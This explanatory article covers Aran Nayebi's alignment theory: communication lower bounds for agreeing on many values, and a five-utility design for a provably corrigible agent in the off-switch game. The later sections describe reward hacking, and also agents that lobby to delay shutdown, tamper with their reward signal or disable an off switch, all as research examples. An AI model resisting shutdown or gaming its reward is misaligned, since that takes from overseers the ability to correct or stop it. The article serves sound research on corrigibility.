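# Aran Nayebi on complexity barriers to alignment and provably corrigible agents

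## Nayebi's background in neuroscience and complexity theory

Aran Nayebi is an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, where he leads the NeuroAgents Lab. Most of his published work is in computational neuroscience. He trains artificial neural networks on tasks that animals solve and compares the networks with recordings of animal brains. Since 2025 he has also worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them.

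In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Aran Nayebi* page, Nayebi writes that nobody can encode "all human values" in AI agents and provably align them, with high probability, without a high computational overhead. This holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. He instead proposes a small set of values that would make an agent corrigible, meaning ready to let the people in charge correct it, modify it or shut it down. Because the set is so small, he can prove guarantees for it. The result about overhead comes from "Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment", which Nayebi presented as a talk at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. The proposal comes from "Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents", a preprint of July 2025, according to the NeuroAgents Lab's announcements. Both papers consist mainly of theorems, and Nayebi's interest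 in proofs predates his work in neuroscience.

### From logic to the retina

At Stanford, Nayebi studied mathematics and symbolic systems (roughly cognitive science), then took a master's degree in computer science, according to the university's *Aran Nayebi* page. In *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), he described his early background as number theory, logic and theoretical computer science, and recalled going to the graduate logic seminar as an undergraduate. The neuroscientist Bill Newsome and the logician Peter Koellner pushed him toward the laboratory. Newsome told him that neuroscience needed more people with mathematical training, and Koellner argued that theories of how the mind works would stay unsettled until someone did the experiments.

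Nayebi started by studying the retina in Steve Baccus's lab at Stanford, where Baccus pressed him to ask which part of a model corresponds to which part of the biology. From 2016 to 2022 he did a PhD in neuroscience under Dan Yamins and Surya Ganguli. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT's McGovern Institute, according to Neurotree's *Aran Nayebi, Ph.D* page, before taking his post at Carnegie Mellon.

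### Networks trained on an animal's task

During the PhD, Nayebi learned a method called goal-driven, or task-optimized, modeling. The researcher trains a network on a task that an animal has to solve, such as recognizing objects, without using any brain data. The researcher then fixes the network's weights, shows it what the animal saw, and checks how well its internal activity predicts the activity of recorded neurons. In *Integrative, Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, a plan for the lab, Nayebi (2024) rejects fitting a network directly to the recordings, even though such a network might predict them very well. Nayebi argues that it would not explain the activity, because a match is evidence about the pressures that shaped a brain area only if training on the task produced it.

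For example, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues compared 41 networks in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, a 2023 conference paper on the ability to anticipate what will happen next in a scene. Nearly all of the networks learned to predict the near future from Physion, a collection of simulated scenes in which objects fall, roll, collide or drape over each other (eight scenarios, about 2,000 scenes each). Some networks predicted the next video frame pixel by pixel, while others divided the scene into ten object slots and predicted those. In the largest group, a vision network summarized each frame, and a small network on top predicted how the summary would change. The vision network had already been trained on a big collection of images or video and was then frozen.

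The team first compared the networks with people. The task was to predict, from the start of an unfamiliar scene, whether a red object would touch a yellow one. Guessing would score 50%. People averaged 74.04%, and the best networks, the pixel predictors, scored between 61.12% and 63.31%, roughly halfway between chance and the human score.

The next test used recordings from the dorsomedial frontal cortex of macaques playing Mental-Pong, in which the monkey moves a paddle to intercept a ball that is hidden for the last part of its flight, about 0.9 seconds on average. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* compared such recordings with networks trained on the game itself. Nayebi's team trained none of its networks on the game, because monkeys learn it without much practice and presumably bring some general grasp of physics to it. The pixel predictors no longer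 did best on this test. The networks that best predicted the neurons' activity were two-stage ones built on vision networks trained on video. One of these, built on a vision network called VC-1, also matched the pattern of human errors reasonably well. VC-1 was trained on about 5.6 million frames of mostly first-person video. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned still images, was not in the winning group, so the amount of training data alone does not explain the result.

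The study compares 41 candidate models and identifies the best of them, but a better one may exist that nobody has built. In Nayebi's plan, the small number of matching models is informative, because if many matched, the data would be too weak to tell them apart.

The more recent *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025), which Nayebi jointly supervised, uses a network to control the body of a simulated larval zebrafish without external reward. A real larva stops swimming for a while when its efforts no longer move the scene around it. The simulated fish has two models of the world, one learned earlier and frozen and one that keeps updating, and it is rewarded when the mismatch between them is large compared with the recent past. With only this reward, it switched between effort and passivity as real larvae do,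 and its internal activity accounted for nearly all the explainable variance in recordings of both neurons and astrocytes (a type of non-neuronal brain cell).

### Inverting a permutation

Nayebi worked in complexity theory before neuroscience. In 2014, while still an undergraduate, he wrote a paper with Scott Aaronson, Aleksandrs Belovs and Luca Trevisan on a problem that matters for cryptography. A permutation f shuffles the numbers from 1 to N, and a solver who is given a number y must find the x that f sends to y. Before receiving y, the solver may study f freely and keep S bits of notes, called advice. After that, the solver can only query f, one input at a time. They studied how many queries, T, the solver then needs.

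For ordinary computers, Martin Hellman found a good method in 1980. If applying f repeatedly runs through all the numbers in one large cycle, the method stores about √N checkpoints, evenly spaced around the cycle. Given y, it applies f until it reaches a checkpoint, jumps back to the checkpoint before that one, and walks forward again until it reaches y. The number just before y is the answer. If N is a trillion, this takes about a million checkpoints and on the order of a million queries. Some version of the method works whenever S·T is at least N, and Andrew Yao proved that no classical method does substantially better.

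Hellman's result is an upper bound on the resources needed, and Yao's is a lower bound. Showing one method that works is enough to prove an upper bound. A lower bound applies to every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet, so testing examples can't prove it.

Quantum computers change the numbers, since Grover's search algorithm finds x in about √N queries with no notes at all. Nayebi, Aaronson and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice*, proved that any quantum algorithm that succeeds on a fraction ε of inputs must satisfy

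T²·S ≥ εN,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For a trillion numbers and a million bits of notes, that means at least about a thousand queries. The best methods known at the time used about a million, so the true cost remained open within that range. But the theorem does rule out an exponential gain from long notes.

The proof shows that a fast algorithm could be used to compress permutations more than is possible. Writing down a typical permutation takes about log₂(N!) bits, and no code can do much better for more than a small share of permutations. The compression scheme selects a random set of inputs, including each with probability about 1/T², and omits the values of f on that set that the algorithm can recover. It adds the S bits of notes, so that a reader can fill the gaps by running the algorithm. This works because a quantum algorithm with T queries spreads a total weight of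 at most T over the inputs it examines, so a weight of only about 1/T falls on the gaps, too little to change the answer noticeably. The gaps save about εN/T² bits and the notes add S. If S were much smaller than εN/T², the description would be impossibly short.

The argument requires the notes to be ordinary bits. If they are a quantum state, using them can damage them. *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice* (2019) explains that including enough spare copies to make up for this makes the compression too inefficient to prove anything useful.

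### How long it takes to agree

Aaronson had earlier counted resources in the same way when he asked how long two honest, rational people must talk before they agree.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible states of the world before it receives evidence, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Agents who start with the same probabilities have a common prior. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal, so the agents cannot agree to disagree. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this is true even if neither agent knows what evidence the other's estimate is based on.

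Real conversations look nothing like this, as one of Aaronson's examples shows. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he will take her number as a summary of everything she knows.

Aumann's theorem describes where the conversation ends, but not how long it takes. Communication complexity measures that length as the number of bits or messages that parties must exchange to complete a task. For a typical function of two n-bit inputs, one held by each party, the parties need to exchange on the order of n bits even to approximate the answer. Aaronson at first conjectured that agreement would require just as much communication, which would have explained why honest people go on disagreeing. He then proved that two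 agents can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1−δ after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that is about two thousand messages, up to a constant factor, and each message can be as short as two bits.

This holds for the same reason that Alice expected 90%. When Bob replies to Alice, his new estimate averages out to hers, given what she announced, so the mean square of his estimate exceeds the mean square of hers by exactly the mean squared gap between them. As long as they differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, each message raises the mean square by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the mean square can't exceed 1, and this level of disagreement can last for at most 1/(δε²) messages. For N agents who talk across a network, Aaronson's bound is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number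 of steps between any two of them.

Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the real puzzle is why people's priors differ. This conclusion has limits that matter for alignment. The agents can agree on a wrong number, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the number they agree on is roughly correct. Computation is a harder obstacle. Agents with limited computing power have to estimate their expectations from samples, and Aaronson's procedure for them takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At the values of ε and δ used above, that exponent is in the billions, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

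The result also concerns a single number. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends it to several numbers at once, with bounds that still do not depend on the size of the underlying problem. But *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when agents announce the action they think best instead of an estimate, the number of bits can be arbitrarily large, even in games of low communication complexity. The only lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols was weak, of order log(1/ε). Nayebi starts from that gap in his agreement paper and asks how much communication many agents with different priors need, at minimum, to agree on many objectives.

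### What a capable agent must contain

Nayebi told the Future of Life Institute that he wants to make AI safety a "provable science", and that theorems about capable agents are valuable partly because nobody should run such agents in the real world to find out how they behave. He expressed a similar preference for proof earlier, in a footnote to the 2024 lab plan. There he calls an approach's failure in industry, despite huge resources, the best empirical case against it, and ranks only a no-go theorem (a proof that something cannot be done) higher. The NeuroAgents Lab's *Research* page describes the study of brains, machines and their effects on society as a single search for the design principles of goal-directed behavior.

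None of these statements includes a claim that the quantum paper or the brain models shaped the alignment theorems, so that link is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A lower bound on what any protocol requires is the kind of result Nayebi was proving as an undergraduate, and one of his co-authors then had written the agreement paper on which the alignment work builds. In June 2026 the lab announced that he would speak on alignment in Paris, at an event for Aumann's 96th birthday.

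Nayebi combines the two interests most openly in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). Engineers have long known that an agent can act optimally by keeping an internal model of its world, and Nayebi asks whether it needs one. To find out, he has the agent bet on what will happen when an action is tried n times in a given state. It must bet either that a certain outcome will follow at most k times or that it will follow more than k times. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. If the better bet wins 75% of the time, an agent with a regret of 2% can choose the worse bet only 3% of the time.

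When this is repeated for every k from 0 to n, the point at which the agent switches sides shows how likely it takes the outcome to be. Nayebi adds up these choices to estimate the probabilities that govern the environment. For one choice of the constants in the theorem, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and a regret of 1%, this bound is about three percentage points. An agent that does well across all these bets therefore has a usable model of its world built into its behavior, whether or not anyone designed one. With a single attempt, the theorem guarantees nothing, because an agent can do well at purely short-term goals without an accurate model. Nayebi also proves a related result that an agent that sees only part of its surroundings must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for clearly different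 predictions.

One corollary is that, under some further conditions, any two agents whose regret shrinks to zero on the same tasks must end up drawing the same decision-relevant distinctions, though they may label them differently. This is close to the assumption behind the brain models, since goal-driven neuroscience has for years expected a network and an animal with a shared task to develop similar internal activity. The result does not establish that real brains meet its conditions, and it does not require an agent to represent differences that its goals never test.

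## The cost of agreeing on many values

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems start with different beliefs and exchange messages until they assign nearly the same value to outcomes.

Nayebi wants this model to cover earlier proposals too. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistant learns a person's goals while helping them. Nayebi points out that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes a common prior, while his model assumes neither.

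### Objectives, agents and messages

The model has M objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible situation. The state space size, D, is the number of distinct situations on which an objective's value can depend. For a chatbot, a situation might be a conversation plus a record of the tools the system used, so D grows quickly. A hundred yes-or-no features give about 10³⁰ situations.

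Each agent has its own prior over the situations, and the prior distance, ν, measures how far apart these priors are. When each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum of the differences across all situations. For example, if there are two situations, and one agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another gives them 0.5 each, ν is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If ν is zero, the agents have a common prior.

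Each agent also has private information, which divides the situations into groups, and the agent cannot tell situations in the same group apart. Everyone knows how the others' groups are drawn, though not which group another agent is in. A message is an agent's current expected value for an objective, and listeners use it to rule situations out. Suppose a request is safe (value 1) in three of four equally likely situations and dangerous (value 0) in the fourth. A human rater with no further information expects 0.75. An AI system that has narrowed the possibilities to the last two situations announces 0.5. The AI system would have announced 1 in either of the first two situations, so the rater rules them out and also moves to 0.5.

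The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1−δ. The rater and the AI system now agree exactly, though neither knows whether the request is dangerous.

Nayebi deliberately assumes favorable conditions. In the basic model, the agents are honest and rational, have unlimited computing power, and lose no messages. He argues that if agreement is difficult even then, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

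### What any conversation must cost

Nayebi's most general result is that, for some objectives and priors, every possible protocol needs at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". The logarithm reflects how precisely the agents must know each other's estimates. Telling apart ten levels of an objective takes about 3.3 bits, and telling apart a thousand takes about 10.

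In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) proves this for agents who share a uniform prior, so the communication is needed even when agents start with the same beliefs. The proof adds up the two-agent minimum over all pairs and objectives, which gives the factors N² and M. This sum counts each pair's conversation separately, but some groups can communicate less. If N agents must agree on the average of their private numbers, one of them can collect the numbers and announce the result, so the communication grows with N rather than N². Nayebi considers M the more basic bottleneck, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with them and care less whether the systems agree with each other.

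The general bound does not contain D. To bring it in, Nayebi restricts the protocols. For one class he proves a minimum of

Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits.

This class limits how much a message can reveal. A one-bit message can be at most β times as likely in one situation as in another, for some fixed β, and the limit is proportionally looser for longer messages. If β is 3, one bit can turn even odds into 3 to 1 at most. The agents must also establish a common prior, using equations from the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, before working toward agreement. Finally, their initial information must be structured so that exactly one chain of confusable situations connects any two situations.

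Nayebi defends the limit on messages as realistic, since agents usually change their minds gradually. But it excludes any message that settles a question outright. The AI system's announcement of 0.5 breaks the rule, because it would have been impossible in the first two situations. (For another class, in which the agents' beliefs must not end up much further apart than they began, Nayebi proves a minimum of Ω(MN²[ν + log(1/ε)]). Because ν is at most 1 there, this adds little to the general bound.)

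### An algorithm and its price

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that reaches agreement, since a lower bound would mean little if agreement were impossible. The algorithm handles the objectives one at a time.

First, the agents pass their expected values around a network. As long as they disagree, some agent receives a surprising message within about N messages and can split a group of situations into smaller groups. Each of the N agents can do this fewer than D times, so this stage takes at most about N²D messages. After each round, the algorithm checks whether a single prior could have produced all the agents' current beliefs. Once it finds one, all the agents reason as if they had started from it.

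The agents then follow Aaronson's procedure for a common prior. Nayebi uses a version of that bound with δ² in place of δ, which gives Nd²/(εδ)² messages, where d is again the largest number of steps between two agents. In the worst case the agents sit in a ring and d is about N. To make sure that all pairs agree at once, he divides the permitted failure probability by N², and to cover all the objectives he divides it by M. Together these steps give an upper bound of

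O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages,

where O means "at most this much, up to a constant factor". The bound is the same if agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of an exact number.

Suppose there are two human raters and one AI system (N = 3), with five objectives (M = 5), a thousand situations (D = 1,000), and ε and δ both 0.1. Leaving out constants, the general lower bound is 5 × 9 × 3.3, or about 150 bits. The upper bound is 45,000 messages for finding common priors plus about 2.7 billion for the rest. Some of that gap comes from conservative steps in the proof. For instance, if all three agents can talk to each other directly, N⁷ becomes N⁵ and the total falls to about 300 million.

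Nayebi describes his bounds as tight up to polynomial terms. This applies to the restricted class of protocols, where the lower bound contains MN²Dν and the upper bound contains MN²D. In the example, with ν at 1, both terms are about 45,000, but the upper bound also includes an added term of 2.7 billion, about 60,000 times as large. MN²D exceeds the added term only when D is above about 60 million, which takes 26 yes-or-no features. The bounds therefore describe how the required communication grows in very large state spaces for this class of protocols, but they are no use for estimating it in a small case.

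They also don't establish that the communication other protocols need must grow with the number of situations. Suppose that the three agents' combined information identifies the situation. There are at most a thousand groups, so each agent can name its own in at most 10 bits. This settles all five objectives in at most 150 bits, however different the priors were. Protocols in the restricted class don't allow agents to name their groups directly in this way.

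### Agents with limited computing power

In Nayebi's model, bounded agents have to work from samples. They can evaluate an objective in a given situation and draw samples from another agent's prior. Each evaluation or sample takes a certain amount of time, which may be longer for a person than for an AI system.

To interpret a message, a bounded agent simulates what the sender would have said in many sampled situations. This requires simulating how the sender interpreted earlier messages, and so on back to the start of the conversation. Every message adds a level to this tree of simulations, so the time grows exponentially with the number of messages. The agents eventually agree, but Nayebi's upper bound on the time is exponential in both N² and D.

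In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and have one objective. ε and δ are both ½, so estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 count as agreement. The agents' conversation must also be hard for an observer to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. The bound is then about 10 to the power 10^13.28 operations. That number has roughly 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has 80 digits by the estimate Nayebi cites.

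This number is an upper bound for one protocol, and a better protocol, or a better analysis of the same one, might lower it enormously. Much of its size comes from a proof that has to work for any number of agents. The exponent contains the factor N²¹, which is about two million even for two agents. If the agents don't have to resemble perfect Bayesians, the bound falls to about 10^37,000. That is still far too many operations for any computer, but it is also still only an upper bound, so the example does not show that agreement must take that many.

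Nayebi's lower bound for bounded agents concerns rare situations. Suppose two priors differ only in the probability of one unlikely situation. If that probability is about one in a million, an agent needs on the order of a million samples before it is likely to see the situation once. Nayebi proves that when the priors differ by ν, any protocol based on these sampling trees can need at least about 1/ν samples before the first message. He then sets ν to about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in D.

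With a thousand situations, this needle has a probability of about 10^(−434). An event that unlikely hardly affects an expected value, because no situation's value can exceed 1. Two agents with the same information and these two priors would already agree to within any practical ε without communicating. The bound is large because the protocol must detect a difference that the agreement criterion ignores. Nayebi notes that the framework can also model rare events, and an objective that concentrates on disasters would make such needles matter. For the more common failures that testers worry about, such as one in every million conversations, the 1/ν version of the bound is more informative. It requires about a million samples, which is expensive with human raters but feasible with machines.

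### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Nayebi concludes from the needle result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" for bounded agents in large state spaces. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective while failing at what its designers wanted. He uses the restricted lower bound that contains D to extend the conclusion to unbounded agents. He restated the conclusion in a June 2026 talk of the same title, saying that there are "no globally unhackable reward functions".

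The theorems show only that, in some cases, a feasible number of samples or messages will leave rare situations unchecked. For reward hacking to follow, the objective must also be wrong in one of those situations, and the agent must find that situation and prefer it because of the error. Nayebi's model cannot establish either condition because it contains no agent that chooses actions in pursuit of a score. The results do imply that nobody can rule out reward hacking everywhere by sampling alone, which is a useful warning for anyone who treats a good average test score as proof of safety.

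*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever policy scores highest on a proxy, an imperfect version of what the designer wants. The paper measures how many bits about the designer's real preferences the proxy contains. It proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Catastrophe here means results well below what an agent acting at random would achieve. For example, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world, which could be much worse than a robot with an untrained network falling over and lying there.

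This is closer to a proof of inevitability than anything in Nayebi's paper, but it also depends on conditions, namely that the agent is very capable and the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. Their remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities, and they prove that doing so by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Nayebi would instead limit what people ask the agent to value.

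### The case for a few values

Because agreement gets harder as M grows, Nayebi recommends that developers choose a small set of values instead of trying to encode all human values. The set can be specific to a deployment or consist of values that almost everyone accepts. A coding agent, for example, needs to write working, documented code but doesn't need to resolve questions in moral philosophy. Nayebi's main candidate for a widely accepted value is corrigibility. Because agreement can also get harder as D grows, he recommends that overseers concentrate on the situations where failure would be most dangerous. He suggests deliberately searching for failures there, setting separate tolerances for those situations, and testing systems over several turns of interaction.

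The second recommendation is still good advice even if reward hacking is not inevitable. When testers can check only a small part of a huge space, it makes sense to check the part where mistakes would do the most harm. But they have to know where that part is, and they can't target dangers that nobody has imagined.

The argument for few values is weaker, because the general bound grows only linearly with M, the number of objectives. With three agents and ε at 0.1, a thousand objectives require about 30,000 bits, less than four kilobytes. A million require about four megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. Nayebi gets an intractable number by letting M grow as large as D, with a separate objective for each of exponentially many situations. Values do depend on context, and people may agree about one kind of case and disagree about another. But their judgments about similar cases are usually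 related, and a value that covers many cases makes a separate objective for each unnecessary.

For those thousand objectives, with D still at 1,000, the upper bound is about 22 quadrillion messages. The best protocol could need anywhere from the lower bound of 30,000 bits up to that many messages, so the theorems don't settle whether a thousand values are too many.

A short list of values can also leave most of the problem unsolved. Cutting the number of objectives from a thousand to five divides the restricted lower bound by 200, which matters little if D is 10³⁰. "Do not harm anyone" is a single value, but whether an action satisfies it can depend on almost anything. In the talk, Nayebi called D the biggest concern for bounded agents. Core values therefore have to be few and depend on few things, or overseers have to accept checking only part of the space.

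These lower bounds all describe the worst case, and real agents may start much closer together. Nayebi acknowledges that training on human data may already make the prior distance ν small. In the worked example, lowering ν from 1 to 0.01 reduces the restricted lower bound from about 45,000 bits to about 600.

The criterion also doesn't require agents to act on the values they agree on. It compares expected values, so an AI system could share its users' estimate of how harmful an action is and take the action anyway. Nayebi points out that an objective can represent whether an action is the best one, so the agents can agree on what to do as well as on how good things are. But nothing in the model makes an agent take the action it agrees is best. This also weakens the argument that real alignment must be harder than the ideal case. That argument holds if real agents have to meet the same criterion,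 but people may want something less demanding. For example, an assistant that asks before every risky step can be safe to use without sharing any of its user's estimates.

### Whether pretraining pays the bill

One reader raised a different objection in an online discussion of Nayebi's two papers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. The reader suggested that human values might be large, complex and fragile, yet still be almost entirely deducible from that text. Developers would then only need to supply a pointer, a short instruction that picks out the right part of what the model has already learned.

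Nayebi replied that pretraining does not escape the bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and building the index already takes the bits needed to tell those possibilities apart. The bound applies wherever developers get those bits. The reader agreed but said that some bits are much easier to get than others. Thirty trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) hold about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

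Nayebi is right about what the theorem counts, but the reader is right that the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard they are to supply. For three agents, 10¹⁵ bits of pretraining text would meet the general bound for about 30 trillion objectives, far more than anyone could list. This does not prove that pretraining is sufficient, because only some of those bits concern values and the bound is a minimum. But the number of bits alone is a poor reason to think that agreeing on a long list of values is out of reach. If there were one objective for each of 10³⁰ situations, the same text would fall short by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The exchange also leaves open whether the text covers the rare situations that matter most, and whether developers can tell that their pointer has picked out the right values.

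## A corrigible agent built from five ranked utilities

Corrigibility, Nayebi's main candidate for a short list of values, has had a standard definition since 2015. That year Nate Soares and three colleagues described an agent with a normal goal and a shutdown button, and set five conditions for it:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
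3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds, including its own successors, also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and his colleagues found no design that met all five, and left the problem open. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) offers what he calls "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

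### Earlier attempts

The conditions are hard to meet together because an agent will resist being shut down if it loses by it and try to bring it about if it gains. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows this with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 points for each petrol car instead. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for delay. It stops lobbying if electric cars earn 2 points each after the press, and lobbies for an earlier press if they earn 2.5.

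Under Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, the agent itself calculates the right balance when someone presses the button. In Holtman's version, the agent receives the difference between what it could have earned without the press and what it can earn afterward, so it gains nothing by hurrying or delaying the press. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying however much influence it had.

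Holtman proves that this works in a large class of environments and states that the agent meets all five conditions. The proof requires that the agent can always keep its reward function intact. For the condition on successors, Holtman assumes that a capable agent will want to keep control of the agents it builds. A drawback of the design is that the agent plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, it paid for an upgrade to petrol production just before the button press and never used the upgrade.

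Nayebi does not cite Holtman's paper, so his claim to be first depends heavily on the words "in the off-switch game". But in slides for a January 2026 talk, he objects to utility indifference in general, arguing that it fails to carry shutdown behavior over to successors and that an agent might arrange in advance to be switched off in bad situations.

Another approach, safe interruptibility, comes from a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong. Their agent pursues its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, and then shuts down. Hudson (2026) writes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent and the signal.

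Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to design an assistant with an incentive to accept human oversight. In their off-switch game, an assistant that is unsure what a human wants can act, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action. Suppose the assistant gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the human knows what they want, because they will block the action when it is bad. But if the human gives the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, the assistant does better by acting at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

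In 2025 Garber and colleagues extended the game to cases where the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. Nayebi reports their surprising finding that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant less likely to wait. He bases his design on this version and adds messages from the assistant to the human.

### The case against a single reward

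In the slides, Nayebi argues that the earlier proposals are all flawed because they give the agent a single number to maximize. His no-go result is meant to show that this cannot work. It starts from any world with finitely many states that the agent only partly observes, and adds three features. Switching off leads to a state that gives zero reward from then on. A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. Some states that people regard as catastrophic give a positive reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five conditions in every such world.

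For example, suppose normal rewards are at most 1 per step and the agent discounts each later step by 10%. Normal behavior can then earn at most 10 in total, while tampering at 2.1 per step earns 21, so the agent tampers. It also avoids switching off whenever continuing has positive value. Nayebi then adds a state that can be reached only through a catastrophe and gives a reward of half the tampering constant, here 1.05 per step. That is more than any normal reward, so an agent that cannot tamper goes through the catastrophe to get it.

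The tampering step assumes that the agent cares about the rewards it will receive after tampering. Holtman's agent judges the future by its current reward function, so it is not drawn to a replacement that gives higher rewards. The catastrophe step assumes that designers have mistakenly rewarded catastrophes. The result therefore shows a risk from flawed rewards and from agents that value the reward signal itself, but it does not cover every way of expressing corrigibility as a single number.

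### The five heads

Nayebi's agent has five utility heads, which are separately defined scores that it maximizes together. The table lists them in order of priority, with a set of weights that satisfies his theorem.

| Head | Score for one round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in how likely the assistant thinks it is that the off switch works | 23 |
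| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in its expectations for a list of other goals | 21 |
| Task | The value of the action if it goes ahead, or of switching off if it does not | 1 |

The low-impact head adapts attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In Nayebi's version, these goals might include keeping the power supply working or keeping the off switch within reach. Since his assistant cannot see the whole situation, he measures how much an action changes what it expects for each goal, then takes the average. If there are two goals, and an action lowers the assistant's expectation for one from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, the average change is 0.2.

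In the original paper, Nayebi compares the assistant's beliefs after its move with its beliefs before it. In the later workshop version, he compares the beliefs after the move with what the assistant would expect if it did nothing while the rest of the world carried on. This avoids penalizing the assistant for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a power cut during a storm.

### One round of the game

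Suppose an assistant wants to move an old database to cheaper storage. Neither it nor the engineer in charge knows for certain whether any program still uses the database. The assistant sees a log with no recorded use in the past year, and the engineer knows which projects are still running. The assistant sends a message and then chooses one of three actions. It can move the database at once, which in this game also means disabling the off switch. It can also switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the engineer either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

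If the assistant waits, sends a true message and changes nothing on its list of other goals, it gets 34 points for deference and 22 for truthfulness. The task adds at most 1 point. If it acts at once, it loses 34 points for deference, and its total is −11 even with a perfect score on everything else.

Theorem 1 states that the best policy for such an assistant always waits, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages and has no unnecessary impact. Within those limits, it pursues the task. This covers four of the five conditions, since a single round leaves no time for successors to matter. The theorem requires the weights α₁ to α₅ to decrease from each head to the next and to satisfy three weight gaps:

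α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

Here B is the largest possible size of the task reward, and |c_min| is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If B is 1 and c_min is −0.1, the three conditions for the example weights are 34 > 33.5, 22 > 11.5 and 21 > 20.

The first gap makes waiting the best move in every situation. Going from −1 to +1 on deference adds 68 points, and waiting can lose the assistant at most 67 points elsewhere: 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task. The worst outcome of waiting scores −10, while the best outcome of acting or switching off scores −11. This is true whatever the human does, so the assistant defers even to someone who often makes mistakes. It also avoids the effect that Garber and colleagues found. But the proof is simple because the conclusion is close to the assumption. Nayebi's assistant waits because its designers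 reward waiting, whereas the assistant in the original off-switch game waits because the human's answer is useful to it.

The first gap does not include switch access, even though that head has the second-largest weight. In the appendix, Nayebi reasons that waiting never disables the switch, so a waiting assistant always scores 0 on switch access. Any other move scores 0 or less, so this head can never count against waiting.

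That assumption can fail if the human approves an action that happens to break the switch. The assistant's score for switch access could then be as low as −1, even though it waited. Waiting could then lose up to 90 points on the other heads, more than the 68 it gains from deference. Raising the deference weight from 34 to 46 would fix this, because waiting would then gain 92 points from deference.

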